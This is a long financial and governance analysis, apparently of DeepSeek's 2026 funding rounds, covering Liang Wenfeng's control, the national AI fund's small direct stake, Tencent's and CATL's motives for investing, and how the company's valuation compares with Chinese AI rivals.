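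Liang also owns High-Flyer, so he would be on both sides of any deal between it and DeepSeek. Chinese law forbids a controlling owner to harm a company through such deals, but the investors could not vote one down. They would have to find out about it and then sue. If Liang died, his 99% of Hangzhou Chengce would ordinarily pass to his heirs unless the company's articles prevented it. Investors who had backed him for his judgment could then have a general partner they had never met.

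Liang's control protects his research program from investors, but it would also let him abandon the program. He could close DeepSeek's models or raise its prices at any time, and an investor who had put in money because of his promises would have no vote on it. According to 刘's account of the leaked transcript, Liang told investors that a company needs a mechanism to keep its own gains limited, because restraint makes success more likely, but none of the reported terms contains one.

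NextFin News saw the lock-up as a way to select patient investors, and it probably does discourage anyone hoping for a quick profit. But shareholders who dislike how a company is run can normally vote against its managers or sell their shares, and DeepSeek's commercial investors reportedly can do neither until 2031.

The investors do have some influence over the next sale of shares. DeepSeek is spending far more than it earns, and a founder who mistreated one group of investors would have trouble attracting another. But that check works only when money is scarce, and in 2026 investors were competing so hard for DeepSeek's shares that Liang could offer the second group no votes either.

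For the June round alone, the case for Liang's control is stronger than the case against it. He had most of the money at stake, and the investors were professionals who could refuse, as at least one did. The structure's weakness is that it has no built-in end. A dual-class company can set a date when the founder's extra votes lapse, or a minimum stake below which he loses them. Either provision would have left Liang in control in 2026 and protected investors later, when his share of the risk is smaller.

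## The national AI fund's direct stake and vote

China's national AI fund is the only outside shareholder in DeepSeek whose vote Liang does not control. It paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28% of the company, the smallest stake in the first round. The fund cannot outvote Liang with that stake, so people disagree mainly about why DeepSeek made an exception for it.

### Where the fund's money comes from

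The national AI fund was registered in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) of committed capital. Almost all of it came from the third phase of the Big Fund, the state vehicle that finances chipmakers, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance. The national AI fund is a limited partnership, and its general partner, the Shanghai firm Guozhi Investment (国智投), manages it.

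The link between the two funds may partly explain why some reports in the spring had the Big Fund leading DeepSeek's round and others had the national AI fund leading it. Either way, most of the money would have come from the same source. On 19 May, Lazarus (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment and that "the check came from the Chinese government." This was premature because the round had not closed.

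The national AI fund supplied just under 2% of the 51 billion yuan, less than the 1.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek reportedly set as the minimum for other investors. Nobody has explained why a possible lead investor put in so little. The fund could certainly have afforded a larger stake, but Liang may have refused to sell it more, or the early reports may have exaggerated its role.

### How well its terms are documented

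The STAR Market Daily reported a July registry entry that confirms the fund's direct stake. The price comes from press reports, some of which round it up to 1 billion yuan.

The Information relied on unnamed sources for its report that the fund has a vote, and so did Bloomberg, according to *Sources*, an entry on the news aggregator Techmeme. Their account is very likely correct, because the law gives a direct shareholder a vote by default. DeepSeek would have had to remove the fund's vote, and no one has reported that it did.

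Only unnamed sources have said that the fund is exempt from the five-year lock-up, and the exemption may matter less than it seems. In October 智东西, relaying a later report by The Information, said the other investors' lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists its shares. According to Yicai, DeepSeek plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Mainland listing rules generally require anyone who bought shares in the twelve months before the application to keep them for three years from the purchase. If DeepSeek files on that schedule, the rule would also cover the fund, which could not sell its first shares until mid-2029 unless it found a private buyer before the listing.

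### What 0.28% can and cannot do

After the first round, Liang controlled the other 99.72% of the votes, so the fund could neither win a vote nor block a major decision. It also could not call a special shareholders' meeting, which requires a tenth of the votes.

The fund's useful rights are those the Company Law gives every direct shareholder in a limited liability company, whatever the size of the stake. The fund can inspect and copy the shareholder register, the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports. It can also ask in writing to see the accounting books and the vouchers behind them. DeepSeek can refuse this request if it has reasonable grounds to think its purpose is improper and could harm the company, and the fund can then go to court.

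The fund's stake also changes how Liang makes decisions. Shareholders of a limited liability company can skip a meeting if they all agree to a decision in writing and sign it. Before the first round, Liang could presumably arrange this by himself. Now he needs the fund's signature, or he has to hold a meeting, ordinarily with 15 days' notice. The fund therefore hears about a change to the articles or a new share issue in advance, even though it can't block either one.

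A shareholder who votes against a merger, a split or the sale of the company's main assets can ask the company to buy back its stake at a reasonable price, even when the vote is certain to lose. The fund can also keep its percentage of the company by buying its proportional share of any new issue, and DeepSeek cannot remove this right without the fund's agreement.

Several of these rights would weaken if DeepSeek listed on a mainland exchange. It would first have to become a joint-stock company, and the law sets higher thresholds for shareholders in those companies.

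| Right | Minimum stake now | Minimum stake in a joint-stock company | Could the fund use it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at shareholders' meetings | none | none | Yes |
| Ask to see the accounting books | none | 3%, held for 180 days | Only before conversion |
| Sue on the company's behalf | none | 1%, held for 180 days | Only before conversion |
| Call for a special meeting | 10% of votes | 10% | No |
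| Block a major decision | more than a third of votes | more than a third of votes cast at the meeting | No |

Unless DeepSeek's articles set a lower threshold for inspecting its accounting books, the fund would have its strongest legal access to internal records in the short period between the first round and the conversion. After a listing, it would rely mostly on the disclosures that every shareholder receives.

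### No golden share on record

A small state stake with special rights, usually called a golden share, can carry more power than its size suggests. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The 1% gave the company almost no votes, so its influence came from the board seat.

No right to a board seat is documented for the fund at DeepSeek. The Information reported in June that investors were not expected to get board seats. It then called the national AI fund the sole exception to the deal's structure, but the differences it listed were the direct investment, the vote and the freedom from the lock-up. That wording does not quite rule out a seat. However, Chinese companies must register their directors, and press reports on DeepSeek's registry changes in July and November describe new capital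 and new shareholders but don't mention a director from the fund.

A veto would be easier to hide than a board seat. DeepSeek could have written one into its articles or a private agreement with the fund, and neither document is public. The same is true of a right to send an observer to board meetings. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against a board seat but weak evidence against a veto.

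### The second purchase

The fund almost certainly invested again in the autumn. In October, The Information put the fund's contribution to the second round at another 1 billion yuan, the same as in June, according to 智东西. After the new shares were registered in November, the STAR Market Daily named 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, the second round's holding platform, in an article carried by 凤凰网科技. The fund was not among them.

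The registry shows the purchase indirectly. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, according to figures in 凤凰网科技. Hangzhou Chengyan took only 3,438,974 yuan of the increase, 智东西 reported, so an existing shareholder must have bought the other 32,237 yuan.

The price of those shares points to the fund. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan, so the whole platform took in about 104.5 billion:

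10 billion yuan ÷ 9.5653% = 104.5 billion yuan

Dividing that by the platform's 3,438,974 yuan of registered capital gives a price of about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. At that price, the missing shares cost:

32,237 × 30,400 yuan = 980 million yuan

This is the amount the fund reportedly paid in June, and adding it to the platform's 104.5 billion yuan gives the round's reported total of 105.5 billion. The registry reports do not name the buyer, but it was very likely the fund, since the amounts match exactly.

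The second purchase brings the fund's stake to about 0.39%. Without it, the stake would have fallen from 0.28% to 0.23%. The fund had a legal right to buy enough new shares to stay at 0.28%, which would have taken about 295 million yuan, but it bought more than three times that amount. DeepSeek must have agreed to sell it the extra shares directly, while commercial investors were competing for places in the partnership.

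The larger stake has an odd effect on the votes. The table assumes that the fund bought all of the missing shares.

| Shareholder after the second round | Registered capital (million yuan) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 5.10 | 25.60% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 1.40 | 7.04% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 3.44 | 17.27% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9.90 | 49.70% |
| National AI fund | 0.08 | 0.39% |

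Liang controls every stake in the table except the last, so in practice nothing has changed. But if he lost control of Ningbo Cheng'en, the older partnership that owns about half of DeepSeek, he would have 49.9% of the votes. Neither he nor the partnership would have a majority, so the fund would decide any ordinary resolution, including the election of directors. If Hangzhou Chengyan had bought the fund's new shares instead, Liang would have had a bare majority even without Ningbo Cheng'en.

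This is probably a coincidence of the stakes' sizes, but it is the one plausible situation in which the fund's vote would matter by itself. For it to arise, Liang, who owns most of Ningbo Cheng'en, would have to lose a serious dispute or die and leave divided heirs. Another sale of shares through one of his platforms would also give him a majority without the fund's vote.

### Three explanations for the exception

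One explanation is that the Chinese state wanted a foothold in DeepSeek. A government hoping to influence a famous company without alarming its staff or foreign customers might well start with a stake this small. It would get legal access to the records and advance notice of major decisions, and it could buy more later, as the fund has apparently done. The golden share at ByteDance's subsidiary shows that the state can get a director without a large stake. This explanation also fits the policy trend, since government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by Lazarus.

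After the first round, the state owned far less of DeepSeek than of some of its rivals. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese ownership records, traced 18.1% of the Beijing company of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, to 18 government bodies, none of them a direct shareholder. Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, another large developer, and Tsinghua University owns a further 3.5%. WireScreen described the state's position at DeepSeek as "the smallest stake, the only vote." Its August figure of 0.28% leaves out the state-backed investors in the Monolith fund, who would add about 0.17%. The second round raised the state's total from under half a percent to about 5%, close to its share of Zhipu, because state investors supplied about 27% of the money for the 17.4% stake sold in that round. But the state holds almost all of its new shares through Liang's partnership,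 so they give it no vote.

The state can also give orders to companies without owning a stake in them. In late April, China's top planning agency told the AI developers Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun not to accept American capital without its approval, Lazarus reported. It acted as a regulator and didn't need a shareholder's vote. If officials wanted to stop DeepSeek from publishing a model, they could issue a similar order, and a 0.28% stake would add very little to their power. The fund's access to information supports the foothold theory better than its vote does, although a regulator can also demand records.

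Another explanation is that having the fund as a shareholder protects DeepSeek. Liang hardly needed 980 million yuan when he was putting in 20 billion himself, and DeepSeek waived its minimum investment, its partnership rule and reportedly its lock-up to let the fund in. Local officials, state banks and state-owned suppliers can see from the fund's stake that Beijing approves of the company. That could help DeepSeek get land and electricity for a data center, Chinese chips while they are scarce, or a quick review of its listing application. Liang would be giving up very little, because the fund can't outvote him.

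The endorsement theory fits the size of the stake better than the foothold theory does. It also explains why DeepSeek would make concessions to the fund that it refused to others. Second-round investors who asked for better terms were told there was essentially no room to negotiate, according to a source in the STAR Market Daily's article. But neither DeepSeek nor the fund has called the investment an endorsement, and no one has shown that DeepSeek received any favor because of it. An endorsement might also hurt DeepSeek abroad. American officials had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List before the fund invested, and the stake gives them one more reason to carry out that decision.

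The most ordinary explanation is that the fund could not join a partnership run by Liang. Its managers have to account for public money and would find it hard to justify handing it to a founder's private company, with no vote and no way to sell without his cooperation. If the fund's rules required it to own shares directly, the Company Law would have given it a vote without any need to bargain for one.

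The STAR Market Daily's article offers some support for this. It reported that another state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules kept it from entering such a structure. The article does not name the investor, and its source was a person at an unnamed "platform."

郑 reported that three state-backed investors, China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities, joined Hangzhou Chengyan without votes. Chinese law bars state-owned companies from serving as general partners but allows them to be limited partners. Any obstacle to the national AI fund joining as a limited partner must therefore have come from the fund's own rules or its managers' caution.

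Such a rule would explain why the fund asked for direct shares but not why DeepSeek agreed, since the other state investor apparently had the same difficulty and got no direct stake. The rule also would not explain the missing lock-up, because DeepSeek could have asked a direct shareholder to sign one. DeepSeek must have wanted this fund more than it wanted the other investor, most likely for its value as an endorsement. The fund probably invested directly because of its own rules, and DeepSeek probably accepted this to gain official goodwill. The foothold theory has the least evidence, though an unpublished veto would change that.

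### What could settle the question

DeepSeek's prospectus would be the most useful document. A company applying to list in mainland China has to describe its shareholders, its directors and any special rights it has given investors. Such rights normally have to end before the listing, but the prospectus should still show whether they existed. A veto for the fund, or a right to nominate a director, would strongly support the foothold theory.

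The simpler explanation is that DeepSeek accepted the fund's standard terms. The fund's contracts with other AI companies would show whether it always buys shares directly, keeps its vote and refuses lock-ups. If it has joined founder-run partnerships elsewhere, it had no general rule against them, and someone must have chosen the DeepSeek arrangement for another reason.

It would also help to know what DeepSeek told the state investor that stayed out. If DeepSeek refused to sell that investor shares directly, the national AI fund received special treatment. If the investor never asked, the comparison between the two is much weaker.

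Evidence of protection would be harder to find. DeepSeek might get quick approval for its listing or a larger allotment of Huawei's chips, but officials could favor the country's best-known AI developer even if the fund had never invested. A better test would be whether similar developers without money from the fund waited longer for the same approvals.

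## Why Tencent and CATL became the largest outside backers

Tencent and CATL were the only outside investors whose reported contributions met DeepSeek's original minimum of 5 billion yuan. They became the largest outside backers partly because they could afford to. Tencent, an internet company, has obvious uses for a language model, but the reasons for CATL, a battery maker, to invest are less obvious.

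### CATL's business and how it invests

CATL (宁德时代) is the world's largest maker of electric vehicle batteries, with 40.2% of the global market in the first five months of 2026. These batteries brought in 192 billion yuan in the first half of the year, or 69% of CATL's revenue, according to *宁德时代回应发起A股史上最大单次回购* (肖, 2026). Batteries that store electricity for power grids and other large sites brought in another 53 billion yuan, 88% more than a year earlier.

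CATL could easily afford DeepSeek's shares. At the end of September it had 370 billion yuan in cash and another 63 billion in financial assets held for trading, according to its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). At its first-half rate of profit, it earns 5 billion yuan in about three weeks.

CATL needed some of that cash to pay its suppliers, whom it owed about 333 billion yuan at the same date. It started paying them faster in the third quarter. *看好明年需求，宁德时代还要回答哪些问题？* (周, 2026) reported that CATL's operating cash flow fell from 26.5 billion yuan in the second quarter to 1.4 billion in the third. Even so, 5 billion yuan was only about 1% of its cash and trading assets.

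CATL has long bought stakes in businesses that it buys from or sells to. 降噪NoNoise's *宁王的资本局，神似英伟达* (2026) counts more than 150 direct holdings, including mines, material suppliers and carmakers. CATL also set up joint battery companies with several carmakers. It also uses other financial incentives to win orders. When lithium carbonate cost about 400,000 yuan a ton, it offered some carmakers batteries priced as if the material cost half that, and asked for about 80% of their battery purchases in return.

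Zeng Yuqun, CATL's founder, has described batteries as just one part of the energy business he wants to build, and has said CATL will buy what it can't develop quickly. In April 2026, CATL proposed paying about 4.1 billion yuan for 49% of the parent of Zhongheng Electric, which makes power supply equipment for data centers. A month later, investors affiliated with CATL agreed to buy up to 38.1% of VNET, a data center operator, for about $942 million. *CATL redraws AI ambitions with DeepSeek, VNET and an energy-first strategy* (Li, 2026) treats the DeepSeek stake as part of the same expansion.

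### The two vehicles behind CATL's 5 billion yuan

CATL's subsidiary Wending (问鼎投资) held about 11.7% of Hangzhou Chengli, the first round's holding platform, according to registry figures that 东方财富网 carried in July. Puquan Capital (溥泉资本), a CATL-affiliated investment firm, held about 5%. Since the platform took in about 29.9 billion yuan, Wending must have paid about 3.5 billion and Puquan about 1.5 billion.

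Wending invests CATL's own money. Puquan may also invest other people's money, as firms of its kind usually do. If so, CATL itself had less than 5 billion yuan at risk.

Two of CATL's filings may show signs of the purchase. One, *2026年半年度非经营性资金占用及其他关联资金往来情况汇总表* (2026), is a table of loans within the group, and it shows that CATL lent Wending 5.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The loans were large enough to cover Wending's part of the deal, but the table doesn't give their purpose, and Wending has other investments to fund.

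The other possible trace is in CATL's third-quarter report, where a line for long-term financial assets rose from 2.9 billion yuan to 11.8 billion in nine months. A small stake that CATL can't sell for years would probably belong on that line. But CATL doesn't explain the increase in the report's list of major changes, so any link to DeepSeek is an inference.

### How batteries serve a data center

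A data center runs day and night, so it needs power even when the wind drops or the grid has a fault. If the supply fails, batteries can take over at once and keep the computers running until generators start. They can also charge when electricity is cheap or when wind and solar farms produce more than the grid needs, and release the energy later. During AI training, thousands of chips start and stop work together, so the site's demand can jump within seconds, and batteries can smooth out these swings.

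CATL already has a product for this market. It helped build a storage system of 35.776 megawatt-hours at a computing center in Lingang, Shanghai, that belongs to the AI company SenseTime, according to 虎嗅's *梁文锋雪中送炭曾毓群* (2026). A megawatt-hour is an amount of energy, and a megawatt is the rate at which a site uses it. The servers in High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster draw about 3.1 megawatts, so a full battery of that size could run them for most of a day's waking hours:

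35.776 megawatt-hours ÷ 3.1 megawatts ≈ 11.5 hours

This ignores cooling and the energy lost in conversion. A gigawatt-scale data center of the kind DeepSeek wants to build would empty the same battery in about two minutes. To run for four hours, it would need 4,000 megawatt-hours, or about 112 systems like SenseTime's.

Such an order would be small for CATL. 海豚研究's *风光宁王，暗藏“虚火”？* (2026) puts CATL's average battery price in the second quarter at about 0.56 yuan per watt-hour and its shipments at 232 gigawatt-hours. At that price the order would be worth about 2.2 billion yuan, and it would equal less than two days of CATL's shipments. 虎嗅 estimates CATL's net profit at about 82 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the third quarter, so the order would earn about 330 million yuan.

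DeepSeek would have to build about fifteen such sites before the profit on their batteries matched CATL's first investment. The four hours are an assumption, and complete storage systems may sell for more than the average battery, but neither would change the estimate much. If CATL invested to help its power business, it must have hoped for more than DeepSeek's own orders. It may want to learn early what large AI developers need, or to have a famous customer it can point to when selling to others.

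### What CATL has told its investors

On CATL's July call, an investor asked why the company was entering the data center business. Management answered that the growth of AI had created a need for infrastructure and that CATL could supply a complete set of energy equipment, according to 宁德时代's *2026年7月24日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026). Management also called the business part of CATL's zero-carbon strategy. The published record doesn't mention DeepSeek.

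The published questions from the next call, in October, covered neither DeepSeek nor data centers, according to 宁德时代's *2026年10月20日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026). By then the press had reported that CATL was joining DeepSeek's second round. These records condense calls with more than a thousand investors, so they may be incomplete, but they don't directly support any account of why CATL bought the shares.

The data center market may also be slow to develop. 财新网's *宁德时代拓展新业务 5个月内入股三家AIDC相关公司* (2026) describes CATL's three purchases as a bet on a market that has yet to take off, and says that AI data centers need only limited storage in the short term. But 海豚研究 lists AI data centers among the reasons CATL's storage shipments rose 93% in the second quarter. It doesn't say how much of the increase came from them, so both accounts could be right if data centers are a small but growing group of customers.

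Neither the call records nor the press accounts of the investment mention a supply or cooperation contract between CATL and DeepSeek, though a private agreement is possible. CATL's power business has documented ties to two companies that supply and house AI computers. CATL signed a cooperation agreement with Zhongheng on computing infrastructure and power systems alongside the investment papers, and CATL and VNET have proposed building gigawatt-scale sites together.

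DeepSeek may have had its own reasons for wanting CATL as an investor. DoNews' *宁德时代为何挤进了DeepSeek的大名单* (2026) argues that money alone did not get an investor onto the list, and that CATL could help with electricity, which it considers AI's next bottleneck. This is plausible because DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale site. DeepSeek also reportedly preferred investors without ties to a rival, and CATL, which sells no language model, fitted that preference better than most technology funds.

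### Research, the share price and financial return

Using AI in its own research and factories is the weakest of the proposed motives for CATL's investment, and it does not appear in either of CATL's call records. The company spent 11.4 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, and AI could help it search for battery materials or spot faults on its production lines. But CATL can download DeepSeek's models for free without owning shares. A shareholder might hope for help from DeepSeek's engineers, though the reported terms of the round don't promise this.

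Huxiu (虎嗅) suggests that CATL needed a story to reassure stock market investors. Its profit growth had slowed from 48.5% in the first quarter to 36.5% in the second and 14.5% in the third. On the first trading day after the third-quarter results, its mainland shares fell 12%, to about half of their May high. DeepSeek is China's most sought-after private investment, so owning a stake in it makes CATL look like an AI company.

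The dates don't fit this explanation very well. CATL's shares peaked on 7 May, and the press reported its interest in DeepSeek on 22 May, so the company can hardly have been responding to a long slump. The second investment also came too early to be a response to the October results. On 6 October, two weeks before CATL published those results, Bloomberg named the company among the largest investors in a round whose term sheets were already signed, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

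CATL could have made its second purchase partly to impress shareholders, since its shares had already fallen by July, but then it would probably have talked about DeepSeek on its October call. It also announced a plan in July to buy back 20 to 40 billion yuan of its own shares, which was a more direct way to support the price.

Financial return is a simpler explanation for the investment. CATL earned 7.4 billion yuan in interest in the first nine months of 2026, according to *宁德时代前三季度营收同比增长56.2%，归母净利润增长31.6%* (卜, 2026). Its cash averaged roughly 350 billion yuan over that period, so it earned about 2.8% a year. At that rate, five billion yuan in the bank would earn 140 million a year. The same amount invested in DeepSeek's first round was worth about 7.1 billion yuan on paper by the second, when the price per share was about 42% higher.

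CATL can't collect that gain yet because of the reported lock-up, and it could still lose money. But it had a lot of cash earning little and a rare invitation to invest. 虎嗅 reports that one investor with 3 billion yuan to spend approached a High-Flyer executive through a personal contact and got only an email address for sending documents. Judging by the size of the sums and the lack of a contract, CATL most likely bought the shares mainly as an investment, in an industry it was entering anyway. It has not given its reasons in these calls.

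### Tencent already used DeepSeek's models

Tencent owns WeChat, the app that most people in China use for messages and payments. In February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, Tencent began adding the model to WeChat's search function and to its own chatbot, Yuanbao (元宝). Its cloud business also offered DeepSeek's models to other companies. DoNews gives a sensible explanation for the changes to WeChat and Yuanbao, though it dates them to early 2026, about a year late. Tencent had more than a billion users, but DoNews considered its own model, Hunyuan, weaker than both DeepSeek's models and ByteDance's Doubao.

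Alibaba and ByteDance each have popular apps and strong models of their own. The competition was moving toward agents, which can order a meal or book a trip for the user. By early June, according to headlines beside TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion from Tencent, CATL and other investors* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen had opened its platform to outside companies' agents and signed up KFC and Luckin Coffee, and Tencent was reportedly treating an agent for WeChat as a top priority. An agent that spends users' money needs a reliable model, so Tencent had good reason to want the best one it could get.

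But Tencent could use DeepSeek's models without buying shares, because anyone may run them and Tencent has its own data centers. Its dependence on DeepSeek therefore explains why it cared about the company's future, but not what it would gain by investing 10 billion yuan.

### What Tencent gets without a vote

Tencent probably wanted more than the 2.8% it got, since in April it had proposed taking up to 20%. But even a small stake without a vote is useful as a hedge in case Tencent's own model, Hunyuan, doesn't catch up with DeepSeek. Tencent's apps may then depend on DeepSeek's work, but Tencent will own part of the company.

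Good relations with DeepSeek could also help Tencent if DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models and Tencent had to buy access. A large shareholder might hope for early or favorable treatment, but the reported terms don't include it.

Tencent may also have wanted to keep DeepSeek away from Alibaba, which was in the same talks before it dropped out. If Alibaba had become the largest outside shareholder, Tencent would have been building its apps on models from a company partly owned by its rival. Tencent's shares give it little protection against this, because it can't veto a sale to Alibaba or anyone else. 智东西 lists 31 new partners in the second round, and neither Alibaba nor ByteDance is among them. But that was for Liang to decide, and there is no evidence that Tencent asked him to exclude them.

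Under the reported ban on poaching, Tencent also gave up the chance to recruit from DeepSeek again. Losing access to some of China's best researchers could make it harder for Tencent to improve its own model.

Tencent could easily afford the investment, as its 2024 net profit was about 194 billion yuan, or 10 billion every 19 days. In an article of 16 November 2026, it called embracing AI a question of life and death, according to a summary on Yicai. A company that believes this will pay a lot for a hedge, even without voting rights, and that is the most convincing explanation of Tencent's investment. This is an inference, however, and Tencent may have bought the shares only because it expected them to rise.

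### Both invested again in the autumn

Tencent and CATL's affiliates each reportedly put about 10 billion yuan into the second round, the same as Tencent's earlier investment and double the CATL group's. The stakes below are look-through stakes in DeepSeek, calculated from the two platforms' registry entries and the reported sums.

| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Stake after first round | Stake after second round |
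|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| CATL and affiliates | 5 | 10 | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Tencent invested through two companies in June, Shanghai Hengxiu (上海珩岫) and Shanghai Zhimian (上海知勉), but used only Shanghai Hengxiu in the second round. Tencent bought 9.5653% of Hangzhou Chengyan, the new holding platform. Three funds affiliated with CATL bought 4.9198%, 4.4410% and 0.2045% of the same platform, also 9.5653% in total. A match to four decimal places is very unlikely to be chance, so DeepSeek probably gave the two groups equal allotments and CATL's side divided its own among the funds.

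Tencent and CATL both invested far more than they needed to keep their percentage stakes in DeepSeek. That would have taken about 3 billion yuan from Tencent and about 1.5 billion from CATL's side. Tencent invested more than three times as much as it needed to, and CATL's side nearly seven times, at the higher price and again without voting rights. Evidently, neither thought the lack of a vote had made the first deal a bad one.

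The second purchase fits Tencent's hedge well. DeepSeek's models were still no easier to replace in Tencent's apps, and Tencent could increase its stake in the company without gaining any control over it.

CATL's larger sum is harder to explain. DeepSeek was raising the money mainly for computing and was planning its own data center, so if CATL hoped to sell it power equipment, it had more reason than in June to build closer ties. CATL might also have wanted more DeepSeek shares simply because the ones it held had just risen by 42%.

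The CATL group's choice of investment vehicles points slightly toward the financial motive. Wending, the subsidiary that made most of the first investment, does not appear among the second platform's partners. The money came through affiliated funds, which may include other people's capital, so CATL's own spending may not have doubled even though the group's contribution did. A company that mainly wanted to supply DeepSeek's data center would gain little from sharing the investment with outsiders, although it could have used the funds just to limit its own risk.

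## What the $50 billion valuation meant among Chinese AI companies

Tencent, CATL and the other outside investors bought into DeepSeek at a post-money valuation of about 351 billion yuan, or $52 billion. That was more than a hundred times DeepSeek's yearly revenue, even at the rate it reached in July. This valued DeepSeek well above Moonshot, its closest private rival, but below Zhipu (also called Z.ai), whose shares trade in Hong Kong.

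### The price in yuan and in dollars

The prices paid for the national AI fund's 0.28% and Hangzhou Chengli's 8.52% both imply a valuation of about 350 billion yuan, and the registered capital allows a more exact check. Hangzhou Chengli took in about 29.9 billion yuan and the national AI fund paid 0.98 billion, so the outsiders supplied 30.88 billion. Suppose both sides had agreed that DeepSeek was worth 320 billion yuan before that money arrived. Its registered capital, which was 15 million yuan, should then have grown in the same proportion as its value:

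15 million × (320 + 30.88) ÷ 320 = 16.4475 million yuan

This matches the July registry entry exactly. Since people also tend to negotiate round numbers, 320 billion yuan was almost certainly the pre-money valuation. That would make the post-money valuation 350.88 billion yuan. In the Reuters article *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*, Baptista (2026) calculated the same figure from Korrun's filing.

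Yicai gave a wider range, 325 to 350.9 billion yuan, in an article carried by 凤凰网科技. The low end comes from By-Health's rounded stake of 0.04%. The company supplied 130 million of the Monolith fund's 2.9 billion yuan, so its exact stake can be worked out from the fund's:

(130 ÷ 2,900) × 0.8265% = 0.037%

Two experts who spoke to the Shanghai Securities News disagreed about why the three filings gave different valuations. Feng Bo, a venture investor, attributed the differences to rounding and the treatment of fund fees. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, thought that groups of investors might have paid different prices. But By-Health and Korrun invested through the same fund, so Feng Bo must be right about those two. Andon Health used another fund, though its stake is consistent with the same price.

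Exchange rates explain very little of the range of valuations in press reports, from $52 billion to $59 billion. Baptista's rate of 6.7717 yuan to the dollar puts the valuation at $51.8 billion, and a November rate of about 6.71 would put it at $52.3 billion. The $59 billion comes from converting the 400 billion yuan figure that circulated in June. Someone may have reached that figure by mistaking 350 billion yuan for the pre-money valuation and adding the 51 billion yuan round, which makes 401 billion, but that is a guess.

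### Revenue, losses and margins

DeepSeek had a reported net loss of about 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million from January to July 2026, after losing 935 million in all of 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, which cites The Information. Its average monthly loss grew from about 78 million yuan to 102 million, even as revenue multiplied. The figures come from unnamed sources.

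Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The Standard gives 82.9% for DeepSeek's API but only 44.6% for the company as a whole. A 44.6% margin means direct costs were about 263 million yuan. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, serving API customers cost about 81 million. Most of the remaining 182 million probably went on the free chatbot.

The reported API margin is also very close to what the ten-month rule in the leaked transcript implies. Under that rule, a server's cost is a sixth of the revenue it brings in over five years, which leaves a margin of 83.3% before electricity costs. Liang seems at least to have described his pricing accurately.

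DeepSeek makes a good profit on each paying customer but loses money overall, because research, salaries and free users cost more than it earns from the API. The net loss excludes most of its infrastructure spending.

### Why annualized revenue looks so much larger

In July, The Information reported that DeepSeek's annualized revenue was $400 million to $500 million. A month later, it reported revenue of $70.7 million for the first seven months of the year. Both figures can be true because annualized revenue scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year. At $450 million a year, the midpoint of the range, DeepSeek would take in $37.5 million a month, more than half of the seven-month total.

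Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualized revenue was $12 million at the end of 2025, or $1 million a month. To reach $37.5 million in July, monthly revenue would have had to grow by about 68% every month, which would produce roughly $90 million from January to July. The reported total is lower, so either more of the growth came late in the period or the two figures count different things. For instance, API customers pay DeepSeek in advance, and a company can count those payments in its annualized figure before it records them as revenue.

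The investors agreed to the price in late May, before most of this growth. If revenue had followed the same steady path, DeepSeek's annualized revenue that month would have been about $160 million, though the lower seven-month total suggests the actual figure was smaller. The investors could see that the new V4 model was selling well, but they had only a few weeks of sales to judge by.

### The price as a multiple of revenue

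Investors often compare unprofitable companies by dividing each one's valuation by its yearly revenue. For DeepSeek, the result depends heavily on which revenue figure they use.

| DeepSeek's revenue | Amount | First-round valuation as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | about 48 million yuan | about 7,300 |
| January to July 2026, scaled to 12 months | 814 million yuan | about 430 |
| Annualized, May 2026 (estimated above) | up to $160 million | at least 320 |
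| Annualized, July 2026 | $400–500 million | 104–130 |
| Annualized, September 2026 (Sacra's estimate) | $1 billion | 52 |

The multiple of 148 in PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* is based on the 500 billion yuan valuation DeepSeek was seeking in its next round, not the June valuation.

The multiples are also a little too high as a measure of the business's price, because the valuation includes cash from the round. If all of Liang's 20 billion yuan had arrived by then, that cash made up 51 billion of the 351 billion yuan, and investors valued everything else at about 300 billion. Using the lower figure would reduce every multiple in the table by about a seventh.

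Rivals' valuations, as multiples of revenue, varied just as widely. 虎嗅网's *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026) put Zhipu's valuation at about 500 times annualized revenue in June, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. According to 李's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026), Moonshot had annualized revenue of just over $200 million in April. Its May valuation of more than $20 billion was about 100 times that, and the $30 billion valuation it sought in June was about 150 times.

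Based on the revenue it probably had in May, DeepSeek was valued at two or three times as much as Moonshot per dollar of sales, though still less than Zhipu. Dividing DeepSeek's June valuation by its July revenue gives a ratio close to Moonshot's, but the two ratios aren't comparable because Moonshot's revenue figure dates from before its valuation.

### Was it China's most valuable AI startup?

Semafor and *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) both called DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup after the round. Whether that was true depends on what counts as a startup. The table converts Hong Kong dollars at 7.84 to the US dollar.

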